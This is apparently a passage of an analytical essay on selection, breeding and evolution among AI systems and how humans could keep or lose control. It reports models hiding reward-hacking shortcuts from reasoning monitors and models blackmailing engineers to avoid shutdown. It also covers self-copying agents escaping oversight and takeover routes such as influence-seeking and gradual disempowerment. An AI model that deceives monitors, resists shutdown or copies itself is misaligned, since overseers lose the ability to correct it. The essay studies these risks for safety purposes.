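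Chess programs show that a system can be very good at a task without resisting control, but they are a poor guide to agents because they can only output moves. They have no tools for copying their own files and no information about the people who run them. An agent that manages a company's servers may have both, so as it gets better at its job, it also becomes more able to evade control, whether or not it ever tries. A breeder can still select for ability while selecting against the inclination to evade control.

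The Price equation gives a rough idea of how much selection that would take. Suppose that each variant of a system has a score for intelligence, *I*, and a score for controllability, *C*, both scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If fitness is *w* = 1 + *aI* + *bC*, average fitness is 1, and the selection term for controllability is

Cov(*w*, *C*) = *b* + *ar*,

where *r* is the correlation between the two traits. If the more intelligent variants tend to be less controllable, with *r* = −0.3, breeders who select only for intelligence will lose controllability without meaning to. To gain it, they have to make *b* larger than 0.3*a*, which means selecting for controllability more than 30% as strongly as for intelligence.

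Müller, Steels and Szathmáry have identified a real side effect, and Boudry is right that breeders can counteract it, but neither side estimates *r*. The calculation also underestimates how strongly breeders must select for controllability, because they can select only for scores on tests of it. If those scores have a correlation of 0.5 with real controllability, breeders must select for them more than 60% as strongly as for intelligence. If the correlation is 0.1, they must select for them more than three times as strongly as for intelligence, which few companies would do.

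### Many breeders

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also object that Boudry and Friederich assume centralised control. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model cheaply, and users, hobbyists and competitors all help decide which versions spread. To them, this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of medieval farmers produced crop varieties without a central programme, often without consciously trying. He adds that different breeders want different things, so AI systems should become more diverse and be less likely to all end up selfish.

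Diversity among breeders is a good answer to the prediction that one selfish type will take over everywhere, but a weaker answer to the worry that someone will breed or release something dangerous. It lowers the chance that every system is bad and raises the chance that at least one is. If 1,000 developers each have a one in a thousand chance per year of releasing an agent that copies itself without permission, the chance that at least one does so is about 63%. With 10,000 developers it is practically certain. For ordinary products the average matters more, but a single release of a system that can reproduce by itself may be enough to cause harm.

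Medieval farmers also had the advantage of slow spread. If one of them bred a bad strain of wheat, it took years to reach the next valley, and the neighbours could notice it before it arrived.

### What breeders cannot see

PNAS published a condensed version of Boudry's reply. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered on 2 July in *Reply to Boudry*, arguing that even human-controlled breeding can go wrong because people will have to judge increasingly complex AI systems by their "phenotype", meaning their outward behaviour. Tests of behaviour can easily miss a rare but catastrophic failure. Boudry responded that breeders have nearly always worked this way. For millennia they chose dogs by how the dogs looked and acted, without knowing anything about genetics.

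Even so, early breeders got some nasty surprises. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention potato varieties that turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. Farmers could recover from such surprises because each one affected a limited number of people, and the survivors stopped planting the variety.

Rare failures are harder to find and contain in AI than in dogs. If a model does something disastrous in one task out of every million, a developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has a 1% chance of seeing the failure, and would need about three million tests for a 95% chance. If customers then give the model ten million tasks a day, it will fail about ten times daily. Every copy of a model also has the same fault, whereas a vicious dog is only one animal. Developers can reduce the problem by searching for the situations most likely to cause failure, but only if they can guess what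 those situations are.

Darwin wrote of breeders in *On the Origin of Species* that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", a line Boudry and Friederich quote. If a trait has a visible part and a hidden part, selecting against the visible part may leave the hidden part unchanged.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check whether a model solved a task properly or took a shortcut, such as exploiting a flaw in the tests. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts unintentionally also affected what the model wrote in its reasoning. Over the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that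 the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent, or about four times as many silent shortcuts as before. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the training was going well. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the silence. The penalised run was small and not part of any released model, so the exact figures may not carry over. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

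Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that an intelligent AI system might work out what its breeders want and hide its selfishness until after its release. They answer that the objection is close to circular, because the system must already be selfish to have a reason to hide it. This answer counts against deliberate scheming, but the result in Google's run did not depend on prior selfishness or on the model having any wants. Training weakened the model's habit of mentioning shortcuts but left its habit of taking them.

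Boudry accepts that blind evolution can produce deception without intention. He argues that a Darwinian account of deceptive AI would need deceptive agents to outcompete honest ones over many generations, whereas in practice companies retrain models they catch deceiving. Google's run suggests that retraining can itself be the problem if it targets the evidence of a fault rather than the fault.

### Whether training can instil good behaviour

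Boudry and Friederich's case holds only if developers can breed for docility that carries over to situations they never tested. Removing visible faults is not enough. The best evidence that developers can do this comes from Anthropic's attempts to stop its models from blackmailing people.

In 2025, researchers placed models from several companies in fictional dilemmas. Some models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026, *Teaching Claude Why*). Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of cases, according to an Anthropic summary quoted by skybrian in *Teaching Claude why*. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has completed the same evaluation without blackmailing anyone.

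A perfect score would prove little if Anthropic had only trained its models to pass that one test. Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models directly on cases similar to the test, which improved their scores but not their behaviour in separate audits. Training on conversations in which the user faces the dilemma worked better. In these conversations, the user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or getting round someone's oversight, and the model, which is in no danger itself, has to give good advice. This training cut the model's own misbehaviour in the fictional dilemmas to about zero. Documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did stories about AI systems behaving well.

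This supports the view that developers can control which traits models acquire, as breeders do. The successful examples were quite unlike the test, so the models must have learned something more general than "do not blackmail engineers". The result is also nearly the opposite of Google's accident, in which training changed what the model wrote about its conduct more than the conduct itself. The method resembles that of a good dog breeder, who selects for temperament rather than good behaviour at shows.

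It is uncertain how general that something is. Zero cases of blackmail in 1,000 trials, for example, would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. The direct training in the same study also gives reason for caution, because its benefits did not extend to the audits.

Breeding for docility therefore seems possible but unreliable. Both methods improved test scores, so a developer looking only at those scores could have mistaken the narrow improvement for a general one. Dog breeders had the same problem, but they could keep a puppy for a year before deciding whether to breed from it, while an AI company may have only a few weeks before its next release.

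### Agreement about going feral

Everyone in this dispute thinks it would be dangerous for AI systems to reproduce outside human control. Boudry and Friederich illustrate the danger with a scenario by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos. Inside a walled jungle, millions of robots fight for control of a factory that builds copies of the winners, so the robots become faster and deadlier with each generation. Systems with such a history could well resist being switched off. The biologist Rainey (2023) warns in the magazine *Max Planck Research* that AI systems able to replicate and vary could rapidly spread beyond human control. Such systems need not be very intelligent. The release on evolvable AI cites the rabies virus, which manipulates the behaviour of mammals without having a brain.

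The dispute is about how close AI has come to this point. In their July letter, Müller and colleagues cite the experiments in which models copied themselves to other machines. They accept that evolution did not produce this ability, but think it could lead to an ecosystem scenario. They had earlier asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the coronavirus came from a lineage shaped by hundreds of millions of years of selection in the wild, whereas people have bred AI for its whole existence. Müller and colleagues replied that they had meant that scientists already knew before 2020 how new diseases reach humans, and that governments could have regulated those routes more strictly.

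Boudry's point about history is the more useful of the two. One of his readers explained it well by distinguishing feral animals from wild ones. Stray dogs, unlike wolves, are feral. They descend from animals that humans bred, and they still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. AI systems have no wild ancestors, so any that escaped would be feral and would start with whatever docility their developers had given them.

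How long docility lasted in escaped AI systems would depend on what maintained it. A stray dog's temperament involves many genes and changes over many generations, each lasting a year or more, whereas fine-tuning can remove an open-weight model's refusals in an afternoon. The first escaped system may well be one that somebody had already altered. Even if nobody had, and docility lowered a copy's chances of surviving, variants without it would become more common at a rate that depended on how fast the copies multiplied. Docility would therefore last for some time, perhaps a long time if the population grew slowly and very little if a malicious person released the system.

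Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They would be guided by the worst outcomes that experts consider possible. Boudry thinks this principle ignores the harm of doing without a technology. He says that opposition to nuclear power led to tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil fuel pollution, and that Denmark suspended AstraZeneca's Covid vaccine for fear of blood clots that Covid caused far more often.

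This argument has some force against halting AI in general, because the benefits forgone could be enormous. It is much weaker against a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, because that would affect almost no present use of AI. Boudry endorses such a ban. The two sides disagree much more about how likely disaster is than about what to do first.

### Central control and its leaks

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry consider central human control over the reproduction of AI systems the most important safeguard. They say this control must be absolute and complete because they expect anything weaker to select for systems that escape it. This selection effect is real, but it does not make imperfect control useless.

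Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 agents make unauthorised copies of themselves, and that one of the ten also hides the copies. Inspectors find and delete the other nine. The inspection has selected for evasion, because the only remaining offender is a hider, compared with one in ten before. But it has also cut the number of offenders from ten to one. If the hider leaves 1.5 times as many descendants per round as an ordinary agent and the total population stays about the same, there will be about eleven offenders after six rounds, and the old inspection will catch none of them. The inspectors have gained six rounds to find a better method, so a control of this kind is worth using as long as someone is working on the next one.

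Leaks matter more when the authorised population is growing. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) proves that limits which hold for each agent can fail for a reproducing population. Suppose a company's authorised agents increase by 10% a month, and each month one in 1,000 starts a copy outside the company's systems. Security teams remove these copies fast enough that their number would halve every month if no new ones arrived. Each escaped lineage therefore tends to die out, but new ones keep arriving, and the number outside settles at about one for every 600 authorised agents. When the company has 600,000 agents, there are about 1,000 copies outside, and when it has six million, there are about 10,000. Faster removal helps, but stopping escapes at their source helps more, because the number outside is proportional to the escape rate.

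Complete control is possible, if at all, only for models whose weights stay on guarded servers. Nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded thousands of times. Governments could still restrict the hardware such models need, and large cloud companies can ask who is renting it. Hijacked household devices could get around these restrictions, though for now they can run only fairly small models.

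### Records, thresholds and selection criteria

Rana and Singh propose lineage records for AI agents, similar to pedigrees for racehorses. These would be especially useful when investigators find that a model has a dangerous habit, because they could look up every system that developers trained from it, merged with it or set up with its memories, and test those systems first. Today's records on Hugging Face are a start, but developers fill them in voluntarily and often incompletely. Distillation would leave the largest gap, because a company that has secretly trained on a rival's outputs is unlikely to list the rival's model as a parent.

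Rana and Singh would also give each agent variant a revocable signature, a code that shows who approved a program and whether anyone has changed it since. If cloud companies and websites refused to run unsigned agents, an agent that altered itself would lose its signature and much of its access. Revoking one signature would disable every compliant copy of a faulty agent at once. An escaped copy on a hijacked device could keep running without a valid signature, but it would have to avoid services that check for one, which would make it harder to earn money.

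Their release thresholds include separate logs of risky actions and shutdown tests that developers specify in advance. The tests would check whether an agent still allows itself to be switched off in situations unlike those it was trained for. This is the right thing to test because training generalises unevenly. The filtered sales agent would pass, however, since its clients can switch it off whenever they like and would find doing so only inconvenient. To detect the problem, a test would have to measure how much work it takes to replace the agent, and whether that work increases from one version to the next.

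Other proposals leave reproduction alone and change which behaviour is rewarded. The abstract by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry calls for reshaping selection pressures so that deception brings no advantage, and Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective criteria for the same purpose. A practical lesson from Google's accident is to keep some evidence out of the criteria. A model's written reasoning remains informative about shortcuts until training rewards or penalises that reasoning, which then starts to reflect what scores well.

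The rule is hard to follow strictly. If a company reads the reasoning of eight finished models and releases the one whose reasoning contains the fewest mentions of shortcuts, it has selected on the reasoning. But choosing one model out of eight amounts to only three yes-or-no decisions, while a training run may adjust a model thousands of times. The weaker selection pressure does less damage to the evidence, and companies could reduce that pressure further by using the reasoning to find and repair faulty training tasks instead of to choose which model to release.

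Hendrycks has also suggested a coalition of cooperative AI systems that would restrain selfish ones. Boudry, who disagrees with Hendrycks on most other points, likewise expects that people will need domesticated AI systems to hunt feral ones. The idea is plausible because software already does much of the work of defending computers against other software. Its weakness is that policing uses resources. If members spent 5% of their resources on it and outsiders benefited equally, the outsiders would grow about 5% faster per round and would double in number relative to the members in 14 rounds. The coalition could prevent this by denying outsiders work or computing power, or people could pay the members for policing.

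It seems safer for AI to search for selfish systems while people pay for the policing and decide which systems to remove, because humans then still control which systems reproduce. A coalition of AI systems that could cut off any system it judged selfish would have great power over everyone who depends on AI, and its members' judgement would come from the same uneven training as that of other models.

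### Rules in late 2026

Existing rules deal mostly with individual systems. Rana and Singh observe that many governance frameworks focus on a system's intended use, capability, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity and monitoring after release. They cite the EU's AI Act and the risk management framework of NIST, the American standards agency. These frameworks can require a company to monitor a product closely without requiring it to check whether the product has become a population of persistent, modifiable agents. The AI Act's introductory recitals do list models making copies of themselves among the risks that the most capable general-purpose models might pose, but recitals only help to interpret the law and impose no duties of their own.

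Company frameworks come closer to the subject when they address loss of control. Google assesses this risk for Gemini 4 Argon separately from misuse, and examines how far AI has taken over its own research and development. It finds that AI is automating some parts of the work, but humans remain involved and the whole process has not accelerated significantly. This bears directly on who designs the next generation. However, an assessment of one model before release is less suited to tracking what its descendants inherit after customers give them new instructions and memories.

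Some researchers want governments to monitor companies' breeding of AI models more closely. 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협*, reports on a joint paper from September by 22 of them, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They propose that companies report how much of their AI research is automated, that regulators station inspectors inside the companies, and that a mechanism exist to slow or pause development that fails safety standards. A resident inspector could find out whether people still choose which models to continue, and could object if they no longer did, but would not detect a hobbyist who downloads an open-weight model and tells it to copy itself.

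## How selection among AI systems could cost humans control

A regulator could inspect every AI system in a country, find nothing wrong with any of them, and still miss a loss of control that builds up across all of them. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that even long discussions of loss of control seldom establish what control is and what exactly people would be losing. Losing control might mean that machines ignore generals' orders, or that citizens still vote but no longer affect what their government does.

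Five arguments suggest that selection among AI systems could cause humans to lose control. In the table, aligning a system means making it do what its owner intends.

| Route | What spreads | Must an AI system want to survive? | Would aligning each system prevent it? | Most doubtful step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence-seeking systems | Models that behave well in order to gain influence | In effect, since influence requires staying in operation | Yes | Training often produces such models |
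| Automated production | Firms that produce and trade fastest | No | Disputed | Firms stop serving their owners |
| Gradual disempowerment | Firms, states and ideas that can do without people | No | No | People who lose their jobs also lose their power |
| Competition among digital minds | Minds that work for little more than they cost to run | No | Only if someone also limits copying | Nobody limits copying |
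| Self-sufficient machinery | Code and hardware that help keep the machinery going | No | No, according to its proponents | No control system can correct the drift |

### Systems that seek influence

The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, argued that training may produce systems that try to expand their own influence. The argument runs as follows:

1. Training tries out a vast number of ways to behave and keeps the ones that score well.
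2. Some of the systems it finds want influence. They score well too, because a good score is a way to gain influence.
3. After release, these systems make themselves useful and look harmless, so people give them more work and authority.
4. Society comes to depend so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together.
5. During a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, some systems fail, and the disturbance spreads to others. The influence-seekers stop cooperating, because nobody can remove them any more.

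The systems could all start misbehaving after the same disaster without coordinating, because each one behaved well to avoid being removed, and the disaster ends that threat for all of them. There may be little warning, since a society that is good at fixing small failures may never see a medium-sized one.

The second step is the most doubtful. Christiano does not know how often training would produce systems that seek influence. It could do so often, because influence is useful for many different goals, while the goal that developers intend is very specific. But training changes successful systems gradually, so a system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it is capable enough to benefit from seeking influence.

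Suppose that one candidate model in 100 seeks influence and always passes the developer's tests, and that the developer builds each generation from the models that passed. Influence-seekers become the majority after seven rounds if ordinary models pass half the time, but only after 90 rounds if ordinary models pass 95% of the time. The danger therefore depends on how well developers can train a model that does its job without seeking influence. Christiano presents the scenario as a result of failing to solve alignment.

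Christiano also describes a slower failure that could happen without influence-seekers. Trial and error works best for goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crimes. A police system can achieve that by preventing crime or by suppressing complaints. As AI gets better at pursuing measurable goals, the results may drift further from what people wanted, much as El and Zou's sales models began to invent details. People would get richer for a while, and they might never all agree that something had gone wrong.

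### Firms that trade with one another

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) describes processes that continue regardless of who carries out the steps. For example, when a group walks to a restaurant, different people may lead at different times, and if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up.

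In Critch's main story, software learns to manage companies, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing come to trade mainly with one another, because firms run by people are too slow. Regulators can't follow what the automated firms are doing, and the firms' goods are so cheap that harm is hard to prove in court. Eventually the firms use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

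Critch tells the story again with engineers losing their jobs before managers, then with banks automating and governments demanding detailed reports. In the last version, countries with looser rules attract the industry, and stricter countries either relax their rules or lose importance. All three versions end the same way because competition keeps favouring whichever firms produce fastest. Critch concludes that fixing or shutting down particular AI systems may not be enough, and that people also need to reduce the competitive pressure.

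It is not obvious why a firm would stop serving its owners if its AI did what they wanted. An automated chief executive that worked for its shareholders would warn them that the drinking water was running out and try to reach an agreement with rival firms. One possible reason is that the owners give up control themselves. Suppose the furniture wholesaler's board meets its automated chief executive every week. A rival that holds no such meetings closes deals faster, so the board switches to monthly meetings and later stops holding them, even though the AI has always followed its instructions. Every board would prefer that all companies slowed down, but none will do so alone.

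The strength of this pressure depends on how much it costs to keep serving people. Suppose two firms each have 100 units of capital and earn 10% a year. One reinvests everything, while the other pays out 5 units a year to support the people who depend on it. The second firm falls behind but always stays at least half as large as its rival, because the fixed payment takes a shrinking part of its growing income. If supporting those people took 10 units a year, the second firm would never grow, and its share of the economy would fall toward zero.

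A growing economy could eventually meet people's basic needs with little competitive disadvantage to the firms that pay for them. The early years are more dangerous because those needs are still large compared with what automated firms earn. This also assumes that larger firms respect the property of smaller ones.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because these institutions can't function without them. In the United States, wages and other payments for work have made up about 60% of national income for more than a century. Consumer spending makes up about 70%, and people can afford it mainly because they do useful work.

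Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Officials can use their discretion, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by AI companies to countries that rely on oil revenue, where governments depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

Ideas and customs have also needed people. A custom that badly damaged the communities practising it tended to disappear as those communities lost out to others. AI systems can now help create and spread ideas. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed a volatile, sometimes hostile character called Sydney. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney, their writing entered the training data of later models, and Meta's Llama 3.1 would adopt the character after a few lines of prompting.

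In this account, selection acts on institutions. Firms that keep people in charge lose business to firms that don't, and countries face similar pressure from their rivals. People might grow richer while their share of influence shrank, or AI might outbid them for land and energy until they struggled to afford necessities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) charts the economic part as a sequence from capable AI to widespread use, lost jobs and people who cannot afford to live. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come late in that sequence, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

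Protecting people in one area can weaken them in another. For example, the state could replace lost wages by taxing AI companies and giving everyone an income. But people would then depend on the state for their living, and the state would no longer need their taxes.

Humans could lose control this way even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked, so Kulveit and colleagues consider aligning individual systems insufficient. Doing so would still help; they suggest, for example, that AI delegates could represent people's interests in negotiations too fast or complicated for people to handle themselves.

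The weakest step in the argument is the one from people losing their jobs to people losing their power. Retired people do little paid work, yet governments court them because they vote and own property. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy. However, Norway's government also relies on working citizens, and pensioners live among workers, soldiers and officials who expect to grow old themselves. Neither example shows how a government would treat its citizens if it needed none of them.

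### Minds that anyone can copy

The economist Robin Hanson has studied how competition would affect copyable minds. His 2016 book *The Age of Em*, as summarised by Kulveit and colleagues, imagines an economy of human minds running on computers. The economy moves too fast for ordinary people to compete in it, and most of its inhabitants are short-lived copies of a few extremely productive individuals.

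Hanson's argument about wages applies to any worker that is cheap to copy. Suppose a job pays $5,000 a month and an AI worker that can do it costs $1,000 a month to run. Each new copy initially earns its owner $4,000 a month, so owners keep making copies, and the extra supply pushes pay down. Pay stops falling near $1,000, where another copy would no longer be profitable. A person who needs $2,000 a month to live cannot take the job at that wage. If the cost of running a copy later falls to $100, pay will fall to about $100 too.

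If chips and electricity were scarce, their prices would rise until they absorbed most of the profit from new AI copies, so whoever owned them could live well without working, even if wages were low. But owners can lose their position too. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with great wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. They also cite Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who consider that people might become too weak to defend their property rights.

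In a 2004 essay on human evolution, Bostrom extends the argument to minds that spend time and computing power on play, friendship or art. These minds cost more to run than minds that only work, so they cannot support themselves when pay is close to the cost of running the cheapest worker. Even consciousness might disappear, if minds found it cheaper to hand their tasks to specialised modules that weren't conscious. Bostrom later used the phrase "Disneyland with no children" to describe a civilisation full of economic activity but with nobody there to enjoy it.

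None of these minds has to disobey its owner or care about its own survival. The argument assumes, though, that owners can make as many copies as they like. A government could license copies or tax them heavily, but without the global coordination Bostrom had in mind, firms in that country would have higher costs than firms elsewhere.

### Machinery with its own needs

The most sweeping argument comes from Forrest Landry. Remmelt Ellen, in *the convergent dynamic we missed*, explains it under the name substrate-needs convergence. It concerns AI that can maintain itself without people, including the mines and factories that make its parts. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* sets out the reasoning in nine steps, which reduce to five:

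1. Self-sufficient machinery must keep learning and replacing worn-out parts, so its code and hardware keep changing.
2. No system, however intelligent, can foresee all the effects of these changes.
3. Some changes happen to help the components involved to last or multiply, and those components become more common.
4. Keeping the original goals in place against this pressure takes more control than any system can have.
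5. Machines need different conditions from living things, so the machinery gradually makes the Earth uninhabitable for life.

Selection acts on components, which need not have goals. Ellen's *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’* (2025) argues that even a single, centrally controlled AI would be a population of such components, because its many parts store different code and wear out at different rates. If the argument is right, aligning the system at the start would only delay the outcome. Landry estimates that the extinction of life would take less than 500 years, partly because factories can make hardware in days or months and new code can build on existing functions.

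The argument depends on its fourth step, which Ellen calls the crux. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* omits the proof and argues only that the conclusion is plausible. Ellen rightly points out in a newer post that anyone who denies that such machinery would evolve must assume that not one of quadrillions of variants ever has an advantage. But this shows only that some selection would take place, and Landry and Ellen's argument requires correction to fail eventually in every possible system. In the earlier example, selection always favoured the sales agents that exaggerated, yet vendors could eliminate them by correcting a third of the copies each year.

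One of Ellen's readers objected that deliberate engineering is much faster than selection, and that an AI could keep many copies of its software that constantly checked one another and switched off any that had changed. Ellen answers that detecting a corrupted file is far easier than judging how a new combination of software, factories and surroundings will behave. Correction also removes only the faults it can detect and leaves the others to spread.

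This is a fair reply, and the hidden shortcuts in Google's training run show that the problem is real. But changes large enough to kill everyone would probably show up in the air, water or climate well beforehand. The machinery could then respond, unless it had already lost the goal of protecting people. Ellen's argument gives good reason to expect drift and to watch for it over very long periods, but it does not establish that nothing could stop the drift.

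The objection about speed has less force against the arguments about firms and states, because in those arguments engineers or AI systems design the products deliberately, and competition only has to determine which designs spread.

### Whether people would stop it

A gradual loss of control would leave people time to react. The philosopher Petr Jedlička argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out most of this reaction. In Jedlička's reading, every feedback loop makes matters worse, both in the account by Kulveit and colleagues and in Atoosa Kasirzadeh's scenario, where smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. Jedlička holds that people decide whether to use what technology makes possible, and expects them to argue about what is happening, organise and come into conflict, so trends may stall, reverse or differ between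 countries.

Kulveit and colleagues discuss taxes on AI revenue, mandatory human oversight and stronger democratic institutions. They regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps, because people will try harder to evade a limit the more value it sacrifices, and because limits work much less well unless countries adopt them widely. A company that profits from replacing workers can also spend part of the profit on lobbying and advertising, which can weaken the political opposition that might have restrained it.

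Public resistance also won't necessarily favour human control. The users who campaigned for GPT-4o, for example, were organised and determined to keep an AI system in service. Conflict between states could push both sides to automate faster, and Christiano names war as one of the moments when he expects a catastrophe. Jedlička adds that the expectation of extremely powerful AI could cause upheaval before any such system exists, just as a rumour can bring down a sound bank. These possibilities make a smooth loss of human control less likely, but they do not make the future much safer.

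The history of firms is little evidence about whether people would keep control of firms that didn't need them. People still run firms after two centuries of fierce competition, which seems reassuring, but every one of those firms needed people.

Stock markets offer a closer comparison, because software already does much of the trading at speeds that no person can follow. After the crash of 1987, American exchanges adopted rules that halt all trading when prices fall too steeply. Traders accept the halts partly because their rivals have to stop as well. A rule on AI would have to bind rivals in the same way, including those in other countries. Jedlička notes that a handful of corporations control leading AI research in the United States, while the Chinese state is investing heavily in its own research. An agreement should be easier to negotiate among so few parties, although both governments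 also want AI for military purposes.

Firms' need for customers is another check, but a limited one. If people lose their incomes, firms lose those buyers, though they can still sell machines and raw materials to one another, or luxuries to the few people who own the machines. Even then, as long as only people and the organisations they control can own property, people ultimately decide how profits are used. That would change if AI systems could hold money and spend it on their own upkeep, as the agent in the Spore.fun experiment did for nearly five months. Kulveit and colleagues propose limits on AI ownership of assets, among other measures.
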